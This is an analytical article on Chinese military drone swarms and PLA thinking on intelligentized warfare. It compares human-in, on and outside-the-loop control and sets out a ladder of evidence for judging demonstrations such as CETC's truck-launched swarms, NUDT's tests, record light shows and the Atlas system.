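# Chinese drone swarms, PLA thinking on intelligentized warfare, and how much control would pass to machines

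## What a drone swarm is, and what the PLA means by intelligentized warfare

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles, usually aircraft, that exchange information and adjust to one another as they carry out a common task. One person cannot steer fifty aircraft at once, so software must make some of the decisions, and designers and commanders choose which ones. Several armed forces are developing swarms, including the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, which has land, sea, air and missile branches. Chinese military writers connect swarms with what they call intelligentized warfare (智能化战争), a coming form of war shaped by AI and autonomous systems.

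### Swarms, scripts and pilots

Experts have no agreed definition of a swarm. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, proposed a working definition: a system of several robots that coordinate their actions to reach a shared goal. Experts also disagree about the minimum size. Some accept two robots as a swarm, while others require at least forty.

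Drones in a swarm coordinate with one another, while those in a scripted formation do not. An external computer commanded all 1,218 drones in Intel's light show at the 2018 Winter Olympics. Each drone in such a show follows its own path whether or not its neighbours are still there. *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (Ditter, 2025) reports a similar distinction by Wang Yingxun, director of the Chinese Society of Aeronautics and Astronautics. He contrasts the algorithms that coordinate a swarm with the "fixed script programs" of single drones, and considers the swarm algorithms much harder to master.

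Many drones flown by many pilots can also look like a swarm from the ground. They may arrive over a target together, but people coordinate them by talking to each other. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli note that if human operators do the central controller's work, the result is arguably no longer a swarm. Needing fewer people is a large part of a swarm's appeal. By one estimate they cite, keeping a single Predator, a large American remotely piloted aircraft, in the air for 24 hours can take up to 168 people.

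Designers can route orders through a swarm in several ways. Under centralized control, one drone receives the operator's command and assigns tasks to all the others, so an enemy who destroys that drone can cripple the group unless another takes over its role. Under hierarchical control, several "squad leaders" pass orders to their own drones. Designers can also have the command broadcast to the whole group and let each drone work out its part. This removes the single point of failure, but the operator cannot always predict what each drone will do. Another option is to give each drone a library of behaviours, such as searching and tracking, and have the operator choose among them. This makes the group more predictable but less able to cope with situations its programmers didn't anticipate. To divide up tasks, the drones may follow a leader, vote, or hold a kind of auction in which each drone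 reports how well placed it is to do a task and the best placed gets it.

### Group-level autonomy

Group-level autonomy means letting software decide how a group of drones divides up and carries out a mission that a person has set. The software mainly allocates tasks, deciding which drones scout, jam, relay or strike, and against what. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe a limited version in which a human operator chooses the target and authorizes the swarm as a whole to attack it. The software then picks the attacking drones based on criteria such as their distance from the target and what they carry. In a more autonomous version, the software also chooses the target.

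Much of the debate about autonomous weapons concerns a single weapon that picks its own target, rather than a swarm. The Pentagon's directive treats a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. According to an analysis in Just Security, the phrase "specific target groups" is broad enough that it could in theory cover a drone whose computer vision recognizes a particular kind of formation. The test also fits groups of drones badly, because software may divide roles, routes and timing among forty drones while a person picks every target. A loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds something to dive on) may pick its own target while operating alone.

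Software that directs a campaign is at the far end of the scale. In *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, Iida describes how Yuan Yun and colleagues at the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's leading research body, divide command into tactics, campaigns and strategy. They class permission to launch an attack as tactical, planning operations and allocating resources as campaign-level, and the decision to start or end the fighting as strategic. Group-level autonomy is usually tactical. Senior officers may decide whether to launch a swarm, but once it is in the air, its software directs the movements of its drones.

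### What an order leaves open

A commander might order a swarm to "find and destroy the command vehicle in this area". CCTV's *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026), a Chinese state television report on a truck-launched system named Atlas, shows a similar test in which the system picks out the command vehicle among three similar-looking targets on a test range, and a drone hits it.

The order specifies an area and a kind of target but leaves at least six decisions open. A person or a program has to plan the search, either sweeping the area in parallel lanes or going first to the tree lines and road junctions where a headquarters is likely to park. The drones need roles, and new roles when the defenders shoot some of them down. When a vehicle with several antennas appears on a camera, it may be the command vehicle, an ordinary radio truck or a decoy, and a person or a program has to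 identify it at some level of confidence.

After the drones identify possible targets, there is still the choice of which to attack. Two vehicles may match, or the only match may be beside an ambulance, which raises the question of how many drones to send and whether to strike at all. Timing also matters, because an immediate strike may catch the vehicle before it moves, while a short delay gives jamming drones time to blind the air defences. The last decision is when to stop. If the vehicle is burning and thirty drones are still flying, they can return to base, keep circling, or look for a second command vehicle that the commander may or may not have meant them to attack.

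A scheme in PLA writing distinguishes three arrangements for human control. With a **human in the loop**, a person controls the drone remotely throughout. With a **human on the loop**, the drones act on set instructions while a person watches and steps in where needed, for example to order a strike. With a **human outside the loop**, the drones interpret the commander's intention and carry out combat tasks without a person stepping in. For the order above, the work would divide roughly like this:

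| Decision | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human outside the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search pattern | Operators steer the drones | Software, under set instructions; the person can redirect it | Software |
| Roles | Operators | Software; the person can reassign drones | Software |
| Identification | Operators, from the video | Software flags a match; the person can check it | Software |
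| Choice of target | Operators | Software proposes; the person can confirm or refuse | Software, from its reading of the order |
| Moment of attack | Operators | The person, if the instructions reserve the strike order; otherwise software | Software |
| When to stop | Operators | Software, at preset limits; the person can call a halt sooner | Software, within any limits set before launch |

"On the loop" covers two different practices. In one, the drones wait for a person to order the strike. CODE, an American research programme, worked similarly, with uncrewed vehicles sending recommendations to a supervisor who could approve them, reject them or ask for more data. In the other, the drones attack unless the person stops them, so the quality of supervision depends on how much time and information that person has. The person might get a minute of video when one drone approaches one vehicle,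 but almost none when forty drones close on several vehicles.

The vocabulary can also mislead readers who know it from American debates. There, a weapon that flies itself is usually said to have a "human in the loop" if a person selects its targets or approves each strike, while the PLA scheme classes the same weapon as having a human *on* the loop.

People still shape the result when nobody can step in after launch, because commanders have already chosen the area, the time, the weapons and the conditions for using them. When the US Air Force began testing Perdix, a swarm of 103 very small drones released from aircraft, planners asked for a flight plan for each drone. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli recount that the planners had to get used to assigning a box of airspace instead, because the drones worked out their own paths in flight. A box limits where a mistake can happen, but it doesn't help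 the software tell a command vehicle from a radio truck.

The wording of the order matters too. In 2020 Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found that test swarms could obey an instruction to go to an area, look for red things and form a boundary around them if programmers had already defined "red thing" and "boundary", but could not carry out an order like "Take that hill". Their study predates today's language models, which can turn a loosely worded instruction into steps, but a commander still has to know in advance how the software will interpret the order. "Find and destroy the command vehicle" is fairly specific, while "Disrupt the enemy's command" would leave the software to decide what kinds of target count.

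### Mechanized, informatized and intelligentized war

The PLA uses the term "form of war" (战争形态) for the main technical attributes of the weapons and systems armies use in a given era. Its writers describe three successive modern forms. Iida draws on a 2013 Academy of Military Sciences book on strategy to describe the first two. Mechanized warfare uses materials and energy to destroy people and equipment, typically with tanks, ships and aircraft. In informatized warfare, information becomes critical to victory. Networks let the services fight as one force, and a cyberattack may paralyse the enemy's chain of command without a shot being fired. Intelligentized warfare adds AI to both weapons and decision-making.

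The command vehicle can illustrate all three. A mechanized army shells the wood where it believes the vehicle is hiding. In an informatized army, a drone sends its picture to a headquarters, where an officer passes the coordinates to a missile battery. In an intelligentized army, the officer gives the order, and the drones find, identify and strike the vehicle.

The third stage entered official language in steps. The 2015 defence white paper went no further than informatization. The phrase "intelligent warfare", another translation of the Chinese term for intelligentized warfare, began to appear in Chinese papers and newspapers around 2017, according to a commentary from NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry. In October 2017 Xi Jinping, the Party's leader, told its 19th congress that the PLA would speed up "military intelligentization", a broader term for the military use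 of AI. The State Council Information Office's *China's National Defense in the New Era* (2019), the next defence white paper, is the decisive text. It said that war was becoming informatized and that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon".

That was a forecast. In the same white paper, the State Council Information Office conceded that the PLA had yet to complete mechanization, urgently needed to improve its informatization and lagged far behind the world's leading militaries. It aimed to generally achieve mechanization by 2020 and basically complete military modernization by 2035. The PLA has therefore been working on all three stages at once. Official interest in intelligentization has grown since. The national five-year plan adopted in 2021 called for intelligentized weapons, and Ditter's study reports that PLA analysts have already concluded that warfare has moved beyond informatization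 into the intelligent era.

The new form of warfare is less clearly defined. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021) surveyed 52 articles that Party, government and military outlets published between October 2017 and December 2020. Most of the writers gave no explicit definition, but described a new stage of warfare that depends on AI and autonomy, combines human and machine intelligence, and extends AI to every military activity. The paper concluded that the PLA had not yet reached an official understanding of intelligentized warfare's fundamental attributes.

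Chinese writers also disagree about how much intelligentized warfare will differ from earlier warfare. Among those Iida discusses, Li Shijiang and colleagues at the PLA's National Defense University rank AI with gunpowder and the steam engine, inventions that made older armies obsolete. Wang Li, of the state company China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), sees intelligentization as continuing and developing informatization. Li Dapeng of the Naval University of Engineering falls between them, treating AI as a kind of information technology that may or may not bring a revolution, depending on how far it develops. If Wang is right, existing headquarters can direct a swarm as one more networked weapon, but if Li Shijiang is right, the headquarters will have to change as well.

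### Who speaks for the PLA

Chinese statements about swarms differ widely in authority. The PLA belongs to the Party, and the State Council Information Office stresses the Party's "absolute leadership" over it. The Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, exercises overall command. Beneath it, five theatre commands run operations, while the services build up the forces. Speeches by Xi and defence white papers state policy, mostly in general terms. The military strategic guideline would go into more detail, as it typically covers doctrine, training and the organization of units, but NIDS notes that the PLA does not disclose it.

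Most of what outsiders know about PLA thinking on swarms therefore comes from lower-level sources. The Academy of Military Sciences leads the PLA's research system, and its researchers write on strategy and command. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) is the PLA's leading institution for scientific research and education, and its journal has published articles on using swarms in an island landing. *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper, publishes articles by officers who contradict one another. Pollpeter and Kerrigan caution that such articles may not represent official policy, though they can reveal which issues the military is considering.

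State firms build the hardware. CETC's logo is on the Atlas launch vehicle, and CCTV reported that a single operator can control up to 96 of the system's drones. Figures like this come from manufacturers promoting their products and reach the public through state media. They describe what the equipment can do, not how much authority a PLA commander would give it.

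## How to judge what a swarm demonstration shows

A film of drones leaving a truck and hitting a target shows at least that the launcher works. Viewers would need separate evidence for each of several further steps to conclude that an ordinary army unit could send the same drones against a live enemy and leave the software to run the attack, though the film may give that impression. Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, found it difficult to evaluate how sophisticated China's "autonomous" and "intelligentized" weapons were. Liang (2026), in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*, reports that even CETC, which builds swarms, has warned that looking impressive is not the same as being combat-effective.

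### A ladder of claims

The claims below run from the easiest to support to the hardest.

| Claim | What footage can show | What it leaves open | What would count as proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many drones launched | The launcher, the pace of launch, a rough count | How many failed off camera | An uncut launch with a tally of failures |
| They hold formation | Steady spacing in flight | Whether the drones sense one another or each follow a script | Testers push one drone off course and its neighbours adjust |
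| They re-plan after losses | The survivors closing a gap | Whether engineers knew in advance which drone would drop out | Outsiders remove drones at random and the rest finish the job |
| They allocate tasks | Drones doing different jobs | Whether software, an operator or a pre-flight plan assigned the jobs | Flight logs in which software reassigns jobs after an unannounced change |
| They pick a target among several | A hit on the right vehicle | What the software knew beforehand, and how often it chose wrongly | Repeated runs with unfamiliar decoys in new positions, errors included |
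| They do so under jamming | Very little, since a camera does not record radio interference | The jammer's power, its distance and what it blocked | An independent team runs the jammer and publishes its measurements |
| They do so against an opponent who reacts | Defenders moving and shooting | Whether the defenders followed a script | Exercises in which the defenders choose their own tactics and sometimes win |
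| Ordinary units can do it | Soldiers at the controls | How much the maker's engineers prepared or repaired | Repeated exercises by several units without the maker's staff |

Scripted drones can also launch in large numbers and keep their spacing. Air & Space's *When is a Drone Swarm Not a Swarm?* describes an attack on Russian bases in Syria in which the drones flew to fixed GPS coordinates and could not cooperate or leave their programmed paths. After the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, journalists and think-tank writers reported swarms there, but according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, such battlefield formations were pre-programmed or remotely controlled. Use in combat is therefore not evidence that drones can act autonomously as a group.

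A demonstration tests re-planning only if something happens that the engineers did not expect. If they know that a certain drone will drop out, they can program the other drones' response in advance, and the film will look the same as if the drones had re-planned on their own. Likewise, if one drone scouts while another jams and a third strikes, a programmer could have assigned those tasks beforehand. A viewer would learn more if the testers removed the only jamming drone halfway through and timed how long the group took to replace it.

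A drone can also select the right target by luck. If it chooses at random among three vehicles, it will hit the right one a third of the time, so a single hit is weak evidence. Five correct choices in a row would have only a 1 in 243 chance of happening by luck, provided the testers moved the vehicles between runs.

In a Chinese review of how interference weakens swarms, 赵 and 仝 match classes of drone with different weak points. Very small drones are prone to Wi-Fi interference and loss of positioning, while fixed-wing drones face radar interference and deception. A statement that a swarm "resists jamming" therefore means little until the testers name the link or sensor they attacked. Drones on a fixed script may also pass a communications jamming test without any coordination, because they aren't waiting for messages from anyone. The test is informative only if the group has to keep re-planning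 while the jammer is on.

An opponent who reacts makes the software's job harder still. 薛, 赵 and colleagues (2024) review combat between swarms with only partial information in *非完全信息下无人机集群对抗研究综述*. They divide the work into assessing the situation, inferring the enemy's intent, planning tasks and choosing manoeuvres, and they list handling incomplete information and modelling complex decisions among the field's remaining challenges. A strike on a truck parked on a test range tests only part of that work, because there is no enemy intent to infer.

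It takes many flights to establish that a swarm would be reliable in ordinary units. A system that fails one flight in four still has about a one-in-eighteen chance of completing ten flights in a row without a failure. If the maker's engineers tuned the drones before each of those flights, the record is also weak evidence of how a regular crew would manage after a week in the field.

### Common traps

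State television and military media show edited video. China Military Online's *When Drones Swoop* (2026) is typical. It shows PLA Army drones scouting and striking an uncrewed boat, with a one-sentence caption. The caption omits the place, the number of drones, the conditions and whether a pilot steered the drone that struck. Editors can also leave out failures, so they need only one success. A system that works one time in five has nearly a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

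A known test range helps the software in less visible ways. Engineers can map the ground beforehand and train the recognition software on pictures of the vehicles it will meet, taken in the same season and light. Decoys can also be too easy to tell from the target, and how they differ from it matters more than how many there are. If only the command vehicle has antennas, the software only has to find antennas. In a real search, it might have to deal with camouflage nets, civilian lorries and burnt-out wrecks, some half hidden under trees.

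"One operator" usually means one person at a screen, and a film of a test could truthfully show that person while leaving out the rest of the team. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a team that ran swarms of air and ground vehicles in OFFSET, a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Over five large field experiments, the team settled into five roles: a commander, an operator, an engineer who monitored the swarm's health, a field operations officer and field support staff. The commander set objectives and changed the plan during the mission, but did not direct the swarm personally.

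The number of drones per operator is also a poor guide to how much the software decides. A person supervising a hundred drones may still approve every strike if the strikes come slowly enough, while a person supervising ten may approve none. To tell these cases apart, an observer needs a record of what the operator was asked, how long each answer took and what the drones did in the meantime.

### Light shows

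The world record for drones in the air at once is 33,615, set at Dujiangyan in Sichuan on 20 May 2026, according to Guinness World Records' *Most remote controlled multirotors/drones airborne simultaneously*. Guinness keeps a separate record for drones flown from a single computer. The company EHang Egret took that record on 3 February 2026 with 22,580 drones in Hefei, DroneXL (2026) reported, and Chinese state television broadcast the show during its Spring Festival Gala. Another Chinese company, High Great, had flown 15,947 to set the record on 17 October 2025, according to Shenzhen Government Online's *15,947 Drones! Shenzhen drone show breaks Guinness World Record again* (2025).

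Most such shows, like Intel's in 2018, are scripted. Ingenia's *How do drone displays work?* explains that a ground station sends each drone its program by radio, and one or more pilots monitor the flight. The High Great drones also followed a script, according to TechRadar's *China smashes drone display world record*. The drones keep their places with a form of satellite positioning accurate to about a centimetre.

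An accident in Orlando, Florida, in December 2024 showed the limits of this method. According to the encyclopedia article *Drone art*, flight path information was missing in a show of 500 drones, and some of them collided. One fell on a seven-year-old boy, who needed open-heart surgery. Drones that could sense one another might have avoided the collisions.

Promotional language can hide whether drones are coordinating with each other or following a script. Oddity Central's *Chinese Companny Sets New World Record with Over 22,000 Drones* (2026) called the Hefei drones "AI-operated" and credited "swarm intelligence". The makers of the 33,615-drone show claim "distributed control", which could mean that the drones adjust to their neighbours or that several ground computers share the load. Without a test in which something goes wrong in mid-air, either show is evidence only that the drones can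 launch and hold a scripted formation. About 25 drones failed to take off in Hefei. The audience was unlikely to notice 25 missing lights among 22,580, but a military swarm that lost 25 jamming drones would have to divide their work among the remaining drones.

### The underwater record

Hively called a Chinese record for underwater drones "much more than a gimmick" in *A Chinese Team Made A Big Splash With A Drone Swarm* (10 November 2026). The record dates from 29 August, and 马 gave the details in the Shaanxi Daily that September, in *116艘水下自主航行器同时航行创下吉尼斯世界新纪录* (2026). Northwestern Polytechnical University and a subsidiary of the company Tianhe Defense ran 116 small vehicles together in the university's outdoor swimming pool. The vehicles used onboard vision to keep formation and travelled a little over 500 metres in about 34 minutes, roughly a quarter of a metre per second. A Guinness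 adjudicator and two professors from other universities watched.

This underwater demonstration is better evidence of autonomy than a light show. Satellite navigation does not work underwater and radio barely does, so a ground station could not hold the vehicles in place as it might in the air. *116 дронов одним роем* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the vehicles corrected their own course, held their depth and returned to their track after straying from it. The independent witnesses also make the count more trustworthy than a manufacturer's figure.

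The record demonstration showed nothing more advanced than holding formation. The published accounts describe no vehicles removed on purpose, no division of tasks and no targets. The setting also favoured the method, since cameras work far better in a swimming pool than in murky coastal water, where a vehicle may lose sight of its neighbours while a current pushes them apart. In *116 drones sous-marins chinois dans le grand bain, c'est un record*, Olivier (2026) asked how the vehicles would cope at sea. A pool test at a quarter of a metre per second does not support the Shaanxi Daily's claim of a breakthrough for real combat.

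### Hawks against doves

In a simulation by researchers at Beihang University in Beijing, which has close ties to the military, five defending drones destroyed five attacking drones in 5.3 seconds. The defenders imitated how hawks choose prey, targeting the most vulnerable attacker, while the attackers used evasive behaviour based on doves (pigeons in some translations). The engineers received a patent in April 2024. The Wall Street Journal reported the study on 24 January 2026 in *China Trains AI-Controlled Weapons With Learning From Hawks, Coyotes*. Inbox.lv's *China Trains AI to Control Weapons Using the Experience of Hawks* summarizes the Journal's account.

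A paper from Beihang and Peng Cheng Laboratory, *Hawk-Pigeon Game Tactics for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarm Target Defense* (2023), describes a closely matching method. Attackers try to reach a target, and defenders try to intercept them first. The researchers modelled aircraft that move in three directions and rotate about three axes, which made the simulation more demanding than one that moves dots on a plane. Each drone made its own decisions, with no central controller. The researchers used interception times to work out where each side would win. Their method did better than the rival methods they tested on win rate, number of captures and time taken.

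The study's subject belongs near the top of the ladder because the drones choose targets and face moving opponents. But as a demonstration, it supports none of the eight claims, because no real drone flew. The hawks' designers also wrote the rules that the doves followed, whereas a hostile air force would study the hawks and look for a manoeuvre that defeats them. The 5.3 seconds depends on the two sides' starting distance and speed, so it does not predict how long a real engagement would last.

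A simulation can also give each drone the positions of all the others, but a real drone has to find them with its own sensors. Duan Haibin, the professor who led the work, has said that Chinese researchers are trying to imitate the eyes of eagles and fruit flies to solve drones' perception problems. Justin Bradley, an aerospace engineer at North Carolina State University, told the Journal that the main challenge is getting such algorithms to work on real drones in realistic combat.

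Other outlets made the result sound stronger as they retold it. DroneXL (2026) called the simulation "controlled testing". BGR's *China Is Using Predators To Train Their New AI Weapons* placed it beside a PLA demonstration in which one soldier controlled 200 drones, although neither piece of evidence supports the other. OECD's *China Develops AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons Inspired by Animal Behavior* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, went furthest and described such swarms as "actively tested and deployed". It is dated 25 January, one day after the Journal's article.

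### The opposite error

Light shows are still good evidence of manufacturing and positioning skill. Their operators have to build or buy tens of thousands of working aircraft, charge them all at once, launch them on time and keep them from hitting one another. *中国团队赶赴美国德州表演无人机方阵* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 on a tour of Texas by the Shenzhen company DAMODA, argues that flying ten thousand drones steadily together tests communications, positioning and scheduling. DAMODA and its American partner made 71,207 drone flights in seven shows far from the company's home base, an average of more than 10,000 per show. A military that wants large swarms needs the same skills, though it cannot count on undisturbed satellite positioning in a war.

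A lack of public footage is weak evidence that the PLA lacks an ability. If the PLA has tested a swarm under heavy jamming against defenders who were free to choose their own tactics, it has good reason to keep the results secret, because they would help an enemy prepare.

One way to fill the gap is to look at what others have already done publicly. When Chinese state media reported that an AI system had beaten PLA pilots in simulated dogfights, Schneier noted in *AI-Piloted Fighter Jets* that observers outside China advised caution but did not rule the claim out. An American AI agent had beaten an F-16 pilot in all five rounds of a DARPA contest the year before. Specialist writing offers another check. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 to learn what Chinese defence experts saw as obstacles to military AI. Those experts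 were writing largely for colleagues and had less reason to boast than a manufacturer, though some may have stressed problems to win funding.

An analyst can then report separately what a system's makers have demonstrated and what the system can probably do. For example, the makers may have demonstrated formation flight, and the analyst may judge that the drones can probably reassign tasks. Separating the two keeps a plausible guess from being reported as fact, as happened with the hawks and doves.

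### What commanders would permit

All eight claims concern what a swarm can do, and none settles how much authority a commander would give the software. A commander may require a person's approval before a swarm attacks, even if it can choose targets well. In a desperate position, a commander may release a much cruder swarm without supervision.

Film is especially unhelpful for judging how much control the machines have. An officer who presses a button on camera may be giving an approval the drones need before they can attack, or may be performing a step the software would otherwise skip. If no approval appears, the editor may have cut it. Better evidence would come from training manuals, rules for the use of force and exercise reports that record who could authorize a strike, how long the authorization took and what the drones did if the link failed before approval came.

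PLA writers treat speed and authority as separate problems. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports that contributors to *PLA Daily* consider drone warfare too fast for China's chain of command and point to Delta, a Ukrainian system, as an example. American analysts doubt that the Party will let officers decide for themselves. Those officers can already tell a command vehicle from a radio truck, but they lack permission to act on their judgement. Software that met every test in the table would also need that permission.

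## Swarms launched from trucks: the record flights and the 2026 tests

Most of the public evidence on Chinese truck-launched swarms comes from CETC, which builds them, and NUDT, the PLA's technical university. CETC flew 200 drones together in 2017, and in 2026 CCTV reported an NUDT swarm of "more than 200", so the numbers have hardly grown. But the claims have moved up the ladder described in the previous section, from launching many drones to having software find a target and strike it.

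### The record flights of 2016 to 2018

CETC announced its first record around the Zhuhai airshow of November 2016, with 67 small fixed-wing drones flying as one group. According to Mönch's *Swarm Intelligence Key to Future Development*, the US Navy had held the previous record with 50. Kania reports in the Jamestown Foundation's *Swarms at War* that CETC worked with Tsinghua University and a company called Posong Technology, and that the drones coordinated over a network with no central node. Chinese media also carried a computer-animated sequence of the swarm hunting down a missile launcher and dive-bombing it.

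The next record was 119 drones, which China Daily's *China launches record-breaking drone swarm* (2017) reported on 11 June. CETC was still using catapults. Feng (2017), in *Drone swarms vs conventional arms*, described huge rubber bands flinging the drones into the air one at a time. China Daily gave the previous record as CETC's own 67, while Feng wrote that CETC had broken an American record, which would fit the American Perdix test of 103 drones.

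CETC then flew 200 drones, though sources disagree about when. Tate (2020), in Janes, a defence publisher, dates the flight to November 2017. The War Zone's *China Conducts Test Of Massive Suicide Drone Swarm* puts it four months after the June flight, which would be October. Yicai Global, a Chinese business news service, reported it as news on 16 May 2018 and called it a national record. CETC probably flew the drones in late 2017 and announced the result the following spring.

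These swarms were much smaller than those in light shows, where a private company had already flown 1,000 drones at Guangzhou in early 2017. But light shows generally use quadcopters, which can stop and hover if a neighbour comes too close. Fixed-wing drones have to keep moving to stay in the air and need room to turn, so keeping dozens of them apart is harder. They also tend to fly faster and farther, which makes them more useful to an army.

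All three flights support the lowest two claims on the ladder, that CETC could launch many drones and that they could hold formation. They don't show the more advanced achievement of a network without a centre, because none of these accounts describes a test in which someone pushed a drone off course or removed one. In an article in the journal *Ship Electronic Engineering*, cited in Ditter's study, Chinese specialists wrote that Chinese swarm research before 2021 had aimed mainly at "large-scale formations and control", while the United States had moved on to combat missions. Kania observed that CETC's tests seemed to follow American ones deliberately, with more drones each time.

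### Launch tubes on a truck, 2020

In September 2020 a CETC subsidiary, the China Academy of Electronics and Information Technology, replaced the catapults with a box of 48 launch tubes on a six-wheeled Dongfeng Mengshi, a light military vehicle. The academy also launched drones from civilian helicopters. According to The War Zone, a video CETC released on 13 October shows up to 11 drones flying in formation, while a person directs them from a touch screen and their cameras close in on mock targets.

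The truck had 48 tubes. The South China Morning Post's *China tests swarm of ‘suicide drones’ launched from a truck and helicopters* also mentions 200 drones, but that was the size of the 2017 flight. Neither figure is a count of the drones that flew in the new test, though readers could easily take it for one. The figure of 200 became more confusing in May 2021, when, according to Ditter, CCTV reported that CETC had tested a new launcher that could fire up to 200 fixed-wing drones. The trucks that Chinese media presented in 2026 carry 48 each, so the 2021 figure may describe several vehicles working together.

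The 2020 video shows unusually clearly that the operator chose the target. Al Defaiya's *China Tests ‘Barrage Swarm’ Launcher of 48 Attack Drones* (2020) describes the operator tapping a target in a drone's camera feed, after which the drones homed in on it. The software flew the aircraft and kept them from colliding. According to the article, it would also spread the drones across several targets so that they did not all dive on the most valuable vehicle. The video is weak evidence for that, since it showed a small group and a simulated attack.

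Predictions about the system's future diverged within days. Tate reported that the Chinese magazine *Ordnance Technology* expected the truck to enter PLA service soon. An unnamed military insider told the South China Morning Post that the drones were still at an early stage, that developers had not solved the problem of jamming, and that the military had found the AI "too slow to react". In 2021 Wang Mingliang, a professor at the PLA's Air Force Command College, called the new launcher a very important step towards a "true swarm", which implies that the PLA did not yet have one.

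### NUDT's "self-repairing" swarm, 2023

NUDT researchers presented a way to counter jamming in a documentary marking the PLA's anniversary in August 2023. They had trained their drones through millions of simulations and hundreds of real flights. *PLA unveils 'self-repairing' drone swarm, interactive AR tech* (Liu, 2023) describes an undated test with dozens of medium-sized fixed-wing drones of different designs, some of which could take off vertically. One by one, the drones lost communication and navigation links with the ground station. They restored the links with help from other drones in the swarm, planned a route, searched a wide area and guided loitering munitions onto a target.

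"Self-repair" here means repairing connections. The published description does not explain the method, but one plausible method is relaying, in which a drone whose link to the ground is jammed sends its messages through a neighbour that still has a working link. This would work if the jammer affected only part of the swarm, but not if it cut off every drone at once.

The test is more relevant than the record flights to two harder claims, that drones can re-plan after something goes wrong and that they can work under jamming, because its drones lost their links. However, NUDT's researchers ran both the swarm and the interference, and the documentary gave no figures for the jammer's power or distance. The drones also stayed in the air, so the test does not show how the group would divide its work after an enemy had shot some of them down.

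### One soldier and more than 200 drones, January 2026

On 20 January 2026 CCTV broadcast details of another NUDT test. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster that carried the South China Morning Post's account, quotes CCTV as reporting that "even a single person can control" more than 200 fixed-wing drones launched together from several vehicles. According to 3DTested, the vehicle was the Swarm-1, which launches 48 drones. At that capacity, a swarm of more than 200 needs at least five vehicles.

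The footage that NDTV describes shows researchers watching the live status of several drones on a screen. Many headlines presented it as film of one soldier flying 200 drones. CCTV's phrase "can control" describes the system's capability, and a viewer could not confirm the number from a status display.

DroneXL (2026) was also sceptical about the word "control", reasoning that the soldier sets objectives and watches while software handles flight paths, collision avoidance and the division of tasks. It added that no person could take over 200 aircraft if the software failed in mid-mission. DroneXL thought the test almost certainly took place in clear weather over ground the researchers had already mapped. Even so, it judged that a swarm working half as well as advertised would make a defender's job harder.

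The more important claim, reported by Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026) of the Asia Society, was that algorithms allocated the tasks and that the drones could shift between scouting, diversion and attack. Xiang Xiaojia, an NUDT researcher, told CCTV that the drones organize themselves through "autonomous negotiation". Xiang added that NUDT had tested an anti-jamming algorithm under electromagnetic interference, and that drones using it could still plan their own paths and search an area together.

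Xiang had said much the same in the 2023 documentary, which also covered training in simulation, algorithms aboard each drone and a wide-area search under interference. CCTV's January broadcast may have presented further progress or partly repackaged the earlier work, so it is weak evidence of an advance since 2023, except perhaps in the number of drones.

### Atlas step by step

On 25 March 2026, CCTV broadcast what it called the first full-process demonstration of CETC's Atlas system. Atlas consists of a command vehicle, a support vehicle and the Swarm-2 launch truck, which first appeared at the Zhuhai airshow in November 2024. CCTV+, the state broadcaster's video service, distributed a 79-second version as *China’s drone swarm system shows precision strike capabilities* (2026).

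The test began with three similar-looking targets on a range. According to a longer Chinese account from CCTV's military channel, the swarm's task was to strike the command vehicle among them. People had therefore chosen the kind of target before the search began, and the software had to identify which of the three objects matched.

According to CCTV, Atlas next carried out "coordinated reconnaissance", identified the command vehicle, opened the launcher and sent out the drones, in that order. It is unclear what did the scouting before the launch. CETC may have sent scout drones up first, which the system allows, or used sensors elsewhere. EurAsian Times (2026) instead reports that the drones launched first and then located the vehicle.

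The drones then locked onto the target in the air, and one of them hit it. Zhang Wei, a CETC engineer, narrated this part over video from the attacking drone's camera. Luck could explain a single hit, and CCTV reported no misses or repeat runs.

CCTV also described abilities that the strike did not test. Zhang pointed out one group of drones sealing off an area, another searching and tracking, and a third circling in reserve. He said the reserves could fill gaps when an enemy destroyed drones or the task changed. That would be re-planning after losses, but no account mentions Atlas losing a drone. Planners can also set the launch order to suit the mission, such as sending jamming drones ahead of attack drones. The aircraft range from a cheap 10-kilogram model to a larger one that carries more equipment. The 79-second clip ends with an animation of a swarm.

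CCTV compared the single operator of up to 96 drones, exactly two truckloads, to one person holding nearly a hundred kites on a single string. Army Recognition's *China’s New Atlas Drone Swarm System Demonstrates How Algorithm-Driven Warfare Becomes Operational* at one point gives the same figure for a single command vehicle. A command vehicle might carry several people, so the two descriptions could imply crews of different sizes.

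### How long a launch takes

The Swarm-2 releases one drone every three seconds to keep them safely apart, so the last of 48 drones leaves 141 seconds after the first. That is slower than the truck The War Zone imagined in 2020, which would launch 48 drones "in a matter of seconds". Two Swarm-2 trucks launching side by side also need 141 seconds. If the second truck waits for the first to finish, launching all 96 drones takes 285 seconds.

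CETC's 2020 drones resembled the CH-901, a Chinese attack drone that flies at about 150 kilometres an hour. At that speed, the first drone would be almost six kilometres away when the 48th left its tube, or about twelve kilometres away when the 96th did, if the trucks launched in turn. For all the drones to attack at once, the early ones would have to circle until the others caught up. An enemy who spotted the first launch would also have more than two minutes to strike a truck that still had drones aboard.

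If the drones did not wait for one another, they would reach the target area about three seconds apart. An operator who had to approve each strike separately would then have an average of three seconds per drone, or one and a half if two trucks launched together. Nobody can check camera images carefully at that pace for several minutes. The speed of the launch would matter much less if the operator gave one approval for a group of drones or targets.

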